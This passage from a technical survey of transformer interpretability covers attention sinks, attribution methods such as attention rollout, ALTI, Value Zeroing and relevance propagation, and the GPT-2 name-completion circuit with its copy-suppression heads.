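Xiao and colleagues trace sinks to the softmax, which makes a head's weights add up to 1. When no token matches what a head responds to, the head still has to distribute all of its weight, and the safest place is a token whose value vector has little effect on the output. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) shows a clear case in Gemma 7B. One head in the first layer attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start token, the special token that opens every input. In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the start token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere. The sink receives the weight that doesn't go to matching tokens, so its weight can also indicate how many tokens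 matched.

The first position suits this role because the causal mask lets every later position attend to it. Its key also has to match almost any query. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are both much shorter than those of other tokens, but that its key points in nearly the same direction as the queries. This alignment makes up for the key's short length, so the score is large whatever the query is about.

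A small experiment supports the idea that sinks form when heads have nothing to collect. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, trained transformers of about a million parameters to find a value hidden among partly random symbols. The first position received an average of 31.6% of the weight when the models also had to predict the next symbol at every position, and 4.9% when they only had to give the final answer. Accuracy was low and about the same in both cases. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the three training runs with next-symbol prediction gave sinks of 45.5%, 8.9% and 40.5%, but even the smallest of these is above the roughly 5% in every run without next-symbol prediction.

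Models differ in how the first position's key comes to match so many queries. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) explains how this happens in the smallest GPT-2. This model adds a learned constant b, called a bias, to every query, so each attention score includes the term b · kⱼ, which doesn't depend on the querying position. This term is unusually large for the first position. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding, and the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into one with a few huge components. The keys pick up exactly those components, and the bias matches them. The table shows how the average weight on the first position changed when the researchers interfered with parts of this mechanism.

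| Change to GPT-2 | Weight on first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Blank the first token but keep its position vector | 0.561 |
| Set the query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Remove all position vectors | 0.099 |
| Give position 1 the vector of position 2 | 0.017 |

In GPT-2, then, the weight on the first position has practically nothing to do with the word that stands there.

Most newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position, instead of adding position vectors. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position in five such models, and the sink hardly weakened in any of them. They propose that the sink forms because the first position can attend only to itself, so its attention output consists only of its own value. When they forced the token at position 16 to attend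 only to itself as well, a second sink formed there. In Llama-2-7B, the share of heads that gave position 16 an average weight above 0.3 rose from 1% to 84%. It rose from 0% to 51% in Qwen2-7B and to 47% in Pythia-1B, but only from 4% to 15% in Mistral-7B.

They also fed the models one token repeated over and over, so that averaging the values changed nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, the huge components that usually mark the first position appeared at every position. Inserting a different token confined them to the positions before it. Results were less consistent in Mistral and Pythia, so an unmixed value is probably one cause among others. The start token is another, since a sink formed at position 16 when Kiya and colleagues moved the token there. In two of the three models they tried, the first position kept most of its sink.

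The two studies looked at different kinds of position encoding, and Kiya and colleagues changed only the rotation of the key, which may be why the studies seem to disagree about whether position encoding causes sinks. In both accounts, the first position has a few huge components that make it easy to recognise. These come from a position vector in GPT-2 and at least partly from an unmixed value in the newer models. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that, for each part they found in GPT-2, some models without it still form sinks, so no single mechanism can explain all sinks.

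In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that the way token vectors spread out over different directions changes about two to three layers before a sink appears. Editing this spread without changing the current layer's attention slightly weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1 but strengthened them in GPT-OSS.

### A brake on mixing

These mechanisms explain how a sink forms, but not how it helps the model. Barbero and colleagues think sinks keep tokens from becoming too alike. Every attention layer averages vectors from different positions, and after enough layers they would lose their differences. A head that puts its weight on the first token does less averaging.

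They derive a bound on how far a small change in one token can spread. Leaving the residual stream aside, a change travels from token to token along chains of attention weights, and the product of the weights in a chain limits its effect. Three steps with a weight of 0.5 each give 0.125. If a sink takes 80% of the weight at each step, each of the three weights drops from 0.5 to 0.1, and their product drops from 0.125 to 0.001.

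Longer texts and deeper models have more such chains, so Barbero and colleagues predicted that both would lead to stronger sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, 46% of heads in the 8B model give the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model. Barbero and colleagues also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and became common as the training texts got longer, although all the models reached a similar training error.

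Their most direct test is less convincing. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they left out the start token. But in their own small models, leaving out a start token that had been present throughout training nearly tripled the prediction error, from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its start token in the same way, leaving it out breaks the model, and a broken model may be more sensitive to changes for other reasons.

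The no-op and brake explanations are compatible, because the first describes what one head does at one position and the second describes how many idle heads affect the whole network. Barbero and colleagues present the apostrophe head as an example of both.

### Active suppression

Cunningham and Muça Cirone disagree with the idea that a sink does nothing. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, the first token's value points away from those of other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, while the others point in slightly similar directions, with an average of about 0.2. They propose that a head gives many tokens small weights that serve no purpose. Because those tokens' values partly share a direction, the small contributions add up instead of cancelling, and the sink subtracts the total.

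A head's output is therefore shortest at some intermediate weight on the sink, rather than when the sink takes all of it. In the worked example, if the first token takes all the weight, the output is that token's value, which has length 0.2. If it takes 0.92, the content word's remaining contribution almost cancels the first token's, and the output has length 0.08. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found the minimum at sink weights well below 1.

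They then shrank the first token's value towards zero in layers 2 to 30. If the sink were a pure no-op, this should have made little difference, but perplexity rose steadily. This is the best evidence against the no-op view. However, the first position attends only to itself, so the change also altered the vector it carries up through the layers, unless the change applied only to what later positions receive. According to Kiya and colleagues, the unmixed value in early layers helps create the sink. Some of the rise in perplexity could therefore come from disrupting the sink's formation rather than from losing what it subtracts.

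The term "suppression" also needs a qualification, because the first token's value opposes the values of other tokens but doesn't usually oppose the output. Its average contribution is positive, at 0.142. When the first token receives most of the weight, the output can point in the same direction as its value even if the other tokens' values don't.

An earlier experiment by Xiao and colleagues bears on this dispute without settling it. They trained a model of 160 million parameters with a modified softmax,

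αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σᵣ exp(sᵣ))

so that the weights can add up to less than 1. The extra 1 works like an additional token whose key and value are both zero, a true no-op. One would expect such a model to have no further use for its first token. Yet when they dropped the first tokens from the store, perplexity rose to 29,214. With one of them kept it was 19.90, and with four it was 18.01.

So the model still used real tokens as sinks, perhaps because a nonzero value was useful. Another possible reason is that the built-in token's score is always 0, so it can take most of the weight only if all the other scores are well below 0, whereas a real token can learn a key that outscores the others. A second model had an extra token with a learnable embedding at the start of every text. It needed no other sink, and its perplexity was 18.01 when this token was kept. The extra tokens in the two models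 differ in both key and value, so either could explain why only the second model needed no other sink.

### Gates and other redesigns

If heads use sinks to keep their output small, a direct way to do so should make sinks unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added a gate after the weighted sum:

zᵢ′ = zᵢ ⊙ σ(W_G hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the normalised vector at the attending position i, W_G is a learned matrix, σ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and ⊙ multiplies component by component. A gate near 0 suppresses the head's output at that position, whichever tokens receive its attention weight.

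With the gate, the first token's average share of the weight across layers fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer it fell from 83% to 4%. The models also improved. In a model with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active per token, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76 and accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. Expanding the feed-forward layers instead, with twice as many added parameters, lowered perplexity only to 5.96. A much smaller gate, with one number per head, lowered it to 5.79.

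Rizwan and colleagues reprint further results from the same study that show which property of the gate matters. When all heads shared one gate, 30.1% of the weight still went to the first token. The share was 29.7% when the gate acted on the values before the averaging, and 36.4% when the gate didn't depend on the input. A gate on the values can suppress a token that no position needs, but it can't switch off a head only at the positions that need nothing from other tokens. The sink almost disappeared only when the gate could switch off each head separately at each position, as the no-op account would predict.

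This also weakens the suggestion by Barbero and colleagues that sinks may be necessary for long texts. The gated models have hardly any sinks, yet Rizwan and colleagues quote a score of 58.8 for them on a test with texts of 128,000 tokens, against 31.7 without the gate. Some limit on mixing could still be necessary, since the gates also limit it. Their average value was 0.116, so they block most of what the heads collect.

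A gate removes one source of error in reading attention weights but adds another. In an ordinary model, a large weight on the first token at least indicates that the head adds little at that position. In a gated model, the weights still add up to 1 but lie mostly on other tokens, even where the gate is nearly closed. A head could give "river" a weight of 0.6 and pass on only 1% of its output. Measures of contribution therefore have to include the gate, because a heat map of the weights alone will look more meaningful than it is.

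A different approach keeps the sink but adds information about the prompt to it. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lifted the causal mask for the first token in a single layer, without any training, so that the token could attend to the whole prompt before the model began its answer. Averaged over four tests with images and text, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.6% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 72.7% to 73.9% for Gemma-3-12B, compared with the same models reasoning step by step. The sink became weaker, and more of the weight went to tokens with content. Disregarding the first token as empty would be a mistake in such a model, because its vector depends on the entire prompt.

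In September 2026, Rizwan and colleagues reported that a smaller sink did not come with better use of context in their small models. They compared models with and without a gate, testing how well each found a value near the beginning of the text and near the end. At the length used in training, the gated model had the smaller sink, 26.1% against 31.6%, but more uneven recall. It did 15.9 points better at the beginning than at the end, compared with 10.9 points for the ungated model.

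The evidence for this is weak. The gap in recall varied more between training runs than between the two models. The paper says that the gated model read less evenly in texts eight times as long, but its table shows the opposite, with a gap of 0.2 points with the gate and 15.2 without. The gates had also barely learned to close, with an average value of 0.686, so the experiment didn't test a gate like Qiu and colleagues'. The conclusion may well still be right, because a head can stop using the first token without spreading its attention evenly over the other tokens. Testing it in large models will require measuring both separately. Rizwan and colleagues found no sink measurements for Kimi K3, which accepts a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and so have no softmax weights to measure.

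## Tracing subject–verb agreement through many layers

To continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", a language model has to use the plural "keys" and ignore the singular "cabinet", even though "cabinet" is closer to the verb. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor. Researchers often test explanations on such sentences because they know from grammar which word should matter.

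The model predicts the verb after many layers, and the attention weights in each layer apply only to the vectors from the layer below. Suppose a head in layer 3 copies the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model will predict the verb. A head at that position in layer 20 could then put all its weight on "cabinet" and still collect the right information. A heat map of layer 20 would make it look as if the model had taken the verb's number from the attractor.

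### How much of a word stays at its position

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) tested whether BERT's vectors still identify the words they started from. They ran 408 short texts, averaging 58 tokens each, through the model. For each layer, they trained a linear map from the vectors back to the input embeddings and checked whether the nearest embedding in the same text belonged to the right token. After the last of the 12 layers, the nearest embedding was the right one for 93% of tokens.

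This doesn't fully justify reading a late weight as a weight on a word, because picking one token out of about 58 doesn't take much information, and the rest of the vector can come from elsewhere. Brunner and colleagues therefore also used gradients to measure how sensitive each vector is to each input token, and expressed the results as shares of the total. A token's median share in the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token had a larger share than the position's own token at 30% of positions.

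*Telling BERT's Full Story* (Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer, 2020) used the same gradient measure to check individual heads on 1,800 texts. For 90% of heads, the correlation between the head's attention weights and its sensitivity to the vectors entering the layer was above 0.85. The correlation between the weights and the head's sensitivity to the original tokens was below 0.5 for most heads after four layers, and the median was below 0.25 in the last four layers. The weights are thus a good description of what a head does with its own inputs, but a poor guide to which original tokens shaped those inputs.

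Pascual and colleagues used only texts of up to 64 tokens because of a proof by Brunner and colleagues. The value vectors in BERT's heads have 64 components, so in a text of n tokens, where n is more than 65, there are at least n − 65 independent ways to change one query's weights without changing the head's output (at least 63 for 128 tokens). Brunner and colleagues suggest removing the part of the weights that doesn't affect the output and call the remainder effective attention. In BERT's middle layers, this removes the large peak on the separator.

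Pascual and colleagues found that heads attending to the separator are sensitive to words from the whole text. They concluded that BERT stores general context there, which Clark and colleagues had doubted. The gradient shares always add up to 1, so they don't show how much a head collects from the separator. The separator's short value vectors suggest that heads usually collect very little from it.

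### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights of a late layer back to the input. Both treat the model as a network in which each position has links to the positions in the layer below. The strength of a link is the attention weight, averaged over all heads. Because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector upwards, they average each layer's matrix of weights A with the identity matrix I:

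Â = ½A + ½I

Attention rollout treats these numbers as the proportions of information that pass along each link. To get the share that travels along one path, it multiplies the links on that path. It then adds up all the paths from an input token to the final position, which amounts to multiplying the matrices:

R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂ Â₁

In a two-layer model with a causal mask and only two tokens, token 1 can attend only to itself. If token 2 attends to token 1 with weight 0.8 in layer 1 and 0.2 in layer 2, averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix halves these weights to 0.4 and 0.1. Token 2's weights on itself become 0.6 and 0.9. Information from token 1 can reach the final vector at token 2 by moving there in either layer 1 or layer 2.

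| Path from token 1 to the final vector at token 2 | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token 2 takes it in layer 1 and keeps it in layer 2 | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Token 1 keeps it in layer 1, and token 2 takes it in layer 2 | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Total | | 0.46 |

Using only the last layer's weight would give a share of 0.2. Multiplying the original weights without adding the identity matrix would give 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84, so the result depends heavily on the assumptions about the residual stream.

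Attention flow uses the same network but treats the numbers as capacities, like the widths of pipes. It computes the largest amount that could flow between the final position and an input token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest link allows, and paths that use the same link share its capacity. In the example, the flow is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for token 1 and 0.6 for token 2. The two don't have to add up to 1, because the method computes them separately. Flow is also slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the work by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow.

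They tested both methods on a small transformer with 6 layers of 8 heads and no causal mask, trained to predict from the beginning of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. It was right 96% of the time. The model predicted this from the vector of a special summary token, so they ranked the words by that token's weights. They then compared this ranking with the effect of replacing each word with a marker for unknown words. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences.

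| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow agree with the ablation much better than the raw weights do. They also correlate better with the gradients, at 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow, against 0.46 for raw weights. However, the raw weights of the first layer, where each position still holds a single word, match the ablation almost as well as a rollout through the whole model. A simple heat map of those first-layer weights would have worked nearly as well for this model, but it took the ablation to show this.

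The advantage nearly vanished on a pretrained model, DistilBERT, which is a smaller version of BERT. When it classified the sentiment of 100 sentences, the last layer's correlation with the gradients was 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses only the attention weights, so in the two-token example it would give token 1 a share of 0.46 even if that token's value vectors were zero. It leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors, and the feed-forward blocks, which can transform or discard what attention has collected. Its shares also can't be negative, so if "keys" raises the score of "are" and "cabinet" lowers it, both get a positive share. The calculation never involves the predicted word, so the shares are the same for "are" and "is".

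Rollout assumes that the residual stream supplies half of the information at every layer, and the errors from this assumption grow with depth. In a model with a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so any credit that rollout traces back to it stays there. If token 2 attends to token 1 with a weight of 0.5 in each of 12 layers, rollout credits token 1 with 1 − 0.75¹², or 97%, of the final vector at token 2. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both of their methods would favour early tokens in such models.

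*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) measured the size of this problem in ten models. It compared the influence rollout assigns to each position with how much the output changes when researchers blank the token there. The average distance between the two was 0.64 for rollout without the residual stream, 0.63 with a fixed residual share, and 0.10 with an adaptive one. Estimates from blanking and from gradients were 0.06 apart. These are averages over many texts, so a good match means that adaptive rollout gets the effect of position right, but it could still pick the wrong word in a particular sentence.

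### ALTI: better numbers to multiply

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, kept the multiplication across layers but replaced the attention weights with a measure of contribution. Their method, ALTI, works as follows:

1. Write the attention block's output at a position as a sum of vectors, one per token. Each vector takes account of the weights, values and output projections of all heads, and of layer normalisation with its divisor held constant. The position's own vector also includes the residual stream.
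2. Measure how far each token's vector is from the output by adding up the absolute differences between their components.
3. Subtract this distance from the length of the output, measured in the same way. If the result is negative, set it to zero. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
4. Multiply the resulting matrices across layers, as in rollout.

Adding up absolute values keeps a few unusually large components from dominating, as they would if one squared them.

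For example, suppose the output at "cabinet" is the sum of (4, 1) from "keys", (1, 1) from "cabinet" and (−1, 0) from "to". The sum is (4, 2), which has length 6. The three vectors are at distances 1, 4 and 7 from the sum, so their contributions before scaling are 5, 2 and 0. "Keys" gets 71%, "cabinet" 29% and "to" nothing. Length alone would have given "to" an eighth of the total, even though its vector points away from the output. ALTI doesn't count such a vector as support, but it also doesn't record that the vector partly cancelled the others.

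Ferrando and colleagues tested the method on a BERT model they had fine-tuned to choose between singular and plural verbs. They removed the highest-ranked tokens and measured how far the probability of the model's choice fell. They then repeated the test, keeping only those tokens. The table averages the results over different numbers of tokens removed or kept, up to half of the sentence.

| Method | Fall after removing top tokens (higher is better) | Fall after keeping only top tokens (lower is better) |
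|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | 0.108 | 0.292 |
| Rollout of vector lengths | 0.273 | 0.152 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.315 | 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.372 | 0.088 |

More than half of ALTI's improvement over ordinary rollout comes from using vector lengths that include the actual residual stream and the normalisation. The rest comes from comparing each vector with the output. ALTI's rankings also varied less than those of gradient methods across ten BERTs trained from different random seeds.

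ALTI still does not account for what the feed-forward blocks do. It also stops before the final step that turns a vector into a prediction, so it gives the same explanation for "are" as for "is".

### Value Zeroing: running the rest of the layer

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, included the feed-forward block by running it. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets the value vectors of token j to zero in all heads of one layer. It leaves the queries and keys alone, so the attention weights stay the same. It then computes the rest of the layer and measures how much the direction of the vector at position i has changed:

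Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(xᵢ, xᵢ without j)

Here xᵢ is the layer's normal output at position i. Repeating this for every token gives a matrix for the layer, and the matrices can again be multiplied across layers.

They collected 4,276 sentences in which one word determines the correct form of another, used half for fine-tuning and tested the method on the other half. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", for example, "pictures" determines that the verb is "do" rather than "does". They masked the verb, and BERT chose the right form in 96% of cases. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave the word that determines the form a larger share than the other measures of mixing did. Raw attention weights gave it less than random scores would.

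To test whether the measures are also faithful, Mohebbi and colleagues compared them with ablation. They combined each measure over all layers and calculated its rank correlation with the fall in probability after blanking each word.

| Measure | BERT | BERT fine-tuned on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout of attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

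Value Zeroing did best, but its correlation of 0.31 is still weak. This may be partly because the ranking includes many words with almost no effect. In one sentence, blanking "pictures" lowered the probability of the right verb by 0.99, which leaves little for the other words to contribute.

Rollout scored much lower here than the 0.71 it reached in Abnar and Zuidema's experiment, which used a model half as deep and trained only on agreement. Mohebbi and colleagues show a BERT example in which the attention-based scores concentrate on the special opening token, which was irrelevant to the task. A sink in each layer can therefore distort the result when rollout multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers.

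Value Zeroing is also slow because it needs a separate computation for every token, which is why *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) calls it computationally heavy.

### Following contributions to the predicted word

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) extended ALTI to the model's output. Its method, ALTI-Logit, explains a word's logit, which is the score the word receives before the final softmax. Because the residual stream is a sum, each vector that attention adds to it changes the logit of a word w by the dot product of that vector with the column for w in the matrix that produces the logits.

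This assigns an amount to each position, so the method then uses ALTI to divide that amount among the original words. In the paper's example, two positions add 10 and 4 points to the score of the next word. If the word "upon" makes up half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, it receives 5 + 1 = 6 points.

We can explain why a model chose one word over another by subtracting each token's contribution to the second word's score from its contribution to the first's. After "A report about the Impressionists", the smallest GPT-2 gives "has" a probability of 2.2% and "have" 0.1%, a difference of 3.1 points in their scores. ALTI-Logit attributes this difference mainly to "report". Contributions can now be negative, so an attractor that favours the wrong verb can count as evidence against the right one.

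The same idea works for word alignment. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* linked each target word to the source position that raised its score most. In the best layer of a German–English translator, this method had an alignment error rate of 26.0%, compared with 48.6% for attention weights. In a larger multilingual model, the rates were 27.3% and 96.4%.

ALTI-Logit measures what the feed-forward blocks add to a score but doesn't trace it back to words, so it leaves out part of the explanation for agreement. The paper found a unit in a late feed-forward block that raises the scores of singular verbs after singular subjects. This unit must receive information about whether the subject is singular, but ALTI-Logit doesn't credit the subject with any of the unit's contribution.

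Gradient-weighted attention, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf introduced in 2021, is a simpler way to account for the predicted word. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the chosen word's score with respect to that weight, sets negative products to zero, and averages over the heads. It then combines the layers roughly as rollout does. The result is specific to the chosen word and takes only one backward pass to compute. But the method discards evidence against that word, and its gradients can be tiny where the softmax is saturated.

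Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the predicted word's score backwards through the network. At each step, including in the feed-forward blocks, it divides the score among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. Sarpong and Commey describe rollout and LRP as the two methods that have become standard for transformers.

LRP, ALTI and Value Zeroing hold the attention weights fixed, so they can miss a word whose influence comes from changing those weights. This seems to happen in subject–verb agreement. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) traced the strongest gradient paths from the subject to BERT's choice of verb. In the last layer, 76% of the gradient within attention went through the subject's key vector, which affects how much weight the subject receives. To account for changes in the weights, AttnLRP, a newer variant of LRP, passes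 half of the relevance to the values and half through the weights to the queries and keys.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, compared ALTI-Logit with both kinds of relevance propagation on 29,000 natural sentences. They also found that the earlier test of ALTI-Logit had mistakenly treated the first subject in a sentence as the right answer, even when the verb belonged to another subject. Using the correct subjects raised ALTI-Logit's score in the smallest GPT-2 from about 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 means the subject always ranks first.

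The table shows the percentage of sentences in which the verb's subject was among the two highest-ranked tokens. It includes only sentences for which the model chose the right verb form.

| Method | BERT base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| LRP | 68.8 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
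| Gradient length | 77.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

ALTI-Logit is best for GPT-2 and AttnLRP for Llama. The length of the gradient, which ties for first in BERT, is hardly better than chance in Llama. Arras and colleagues can't yet explain why the model families differ so much. In the Llama examples they inspected, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of importance to the first token of the text as well as to the subject. A method chosen for one model family may therefore work badly on another.

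These scores measure how well an explanation matches the grammar, but a model may have other clues. In a phrase such as "many people have", both "many" and "people" indicate a plural verb. Ferrando and colleagues dropped two groups of test sentences for this reason. In natural text, an explanation that highlights "many" would count as wrong even if the model had relied on that word.

Arras and colleagues excluded rollout from their comparison because earlier studies had found it inferior. They note that relevance propagation had also outperformed gradient-weighted attention in tests by its developers. Rollout now serves mostly as a baseline for newer methods, as in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which applies it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports that its method, which compares a model's activations on different texts, outperforms both rollout and raw attention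 on text classification with Llama 2.

Rollout can still be better than using the last layer alone. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tested both on a small vision transformer, whose tokens are patches of an image. It removed the highest-ranked patches first and measured how much of the model's confidence remained, so a lower score is better. Rollout scored 0.211 and the last layer's weights scored 0.367. On a second set of images, rollout again did better than the last layer, but both did worse than a method that hides parts of the image and measures how the output changes. The paper suggests that the attention patterns from pretraining only partly matched what the fine-tuned model based its decisions on.

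## Circuits that complete a name and pick an answer

Methods that hold the attention weights fixed, such as ALTI and Value Zeroing, can't explain why a head gave one word more weight than another. Researchers who study circuits, which are sets of heads and other components that together carry out a particular behaviour, try to explain that as well.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues separate where a head looks from what it writes by merging its four matrices into two, W_QK = W_QᵀW_K and W_OV = W_O W_V:

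- query–key: sᵢⱼ = hᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ / √dₖ
- value–output: oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_OV hⱼ

Two heads could have the same W_QK and opposite W_OV. Their heat maps would be identical, but when both attended to "Mary", one would raise the score of "Mary" as the next word and the other would lower it.

The split also lets researchers study a head without running the model on a text. They multiply a word's vector by W_OV and then by the matrix that produces the logits. The result shows which next words the head would make more likely if it gave all its attention weight to that word. Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in single-layer models use much of their capacity for copying, so attending to a word makes that word more likely to come next.

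### Completing "John gave a drink to"

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that the smallest GPT-2 uses to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", since John is giving the drink. They generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences.

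To test a head, they swapped its output with the one it gives on a different prompt. They call the method path patching:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, and record every head's output in both.
2. Run the original again, giving the tested head its output from the copy and holding all other heads at their original outputs.
3. Record what a chosen receiver, such as the final prediction or another head's query, gets in this run.
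4. Run the original once more, changing only what the receiver gets, and measure how far the logit difference falls.

The copy has the same grammar but no repeated name, so the swap removes only the information about who is who. Holding the other heads fixed isolates one component's direct effect on another from any effect that passes through a third head.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the prediction and found 26 heads, out of 144, which they sorted into seven groups. Layer and head numbers in GPT-2 start from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head of the tenth layer.

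| Group | Heads | Looks from | Looks at | Passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | which word came before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | where the name occurred before |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | where the name occurred before |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
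| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | the opposite of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | one or both names | mostly names |

The name movers give the right name 59% of their weight on average. The more weight they give a name, the more they raise its logit (correlation above 0.81). When Wang and colleagues passed many names through each head's W_OV, the input name was among the five most favoured next words over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. So for these three heads, a large weight on "Mary" means that the head is promoting "Mary".

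The S-inhibition heads cause the name movers to attend to "Mary" rather than "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the path from these heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers' attention weight shifted from "Mary" to the first "John". The S-inhibition heads place 51% of their own weight on the second "John", so a heat map of their attention would highlight "John" even though they help the model output "Mary".

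Their signal to the name movers could specify which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences in which they had changed the names, the positions or both. The table shows the resulting logit difference, which is negative when the wrong name has the higher logit.

| Name in the signal | Original position | Reversed position |
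|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position is enough to make the model predict "John", but reversing the name is not. The S-inhibition heads therefore mostly pass on a pointer to a position in the sentence. They barely attend to that position themselves, and instead read the pointer from the second "John", where the duplicate-token and induction heads have already stored it. Patching those earlier heads with a changed position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads, while changing the name but not the position did less than 8% as much.

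If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. To test this, Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part about the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The model assigned a higher probability to the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. They admit that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

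The circuit is an incomplete explanation. With all other heads replaced by their average output, the 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1, so a close match doesn't prove that a circuit includes everything the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compared the two. For some sets of heads, the logit differences were up to 3.09 apart. They also left the feed-forward blocks in place throughout, and the model can't do the task with only the first of these blocks.

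### Heads that attend to "Mary" and lower its probability

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the correct name much as the name movers do, but their output lowers its logit. Path patching these heads raised the logit difference. When Wang and colleagues reversed the sign of W_OV, the heads passed the copying test 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines what head 10.7 does on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict a second "love". The head attends to the first "love" and lowers that word's score, which makes "war" more likely. The paper calls this copy suppression.

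They tested the two halves of the head separately, using its matrices:

- **Value–output:** for 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token lowers that token's own logit more than almost any other (it is among the ten that fall most).
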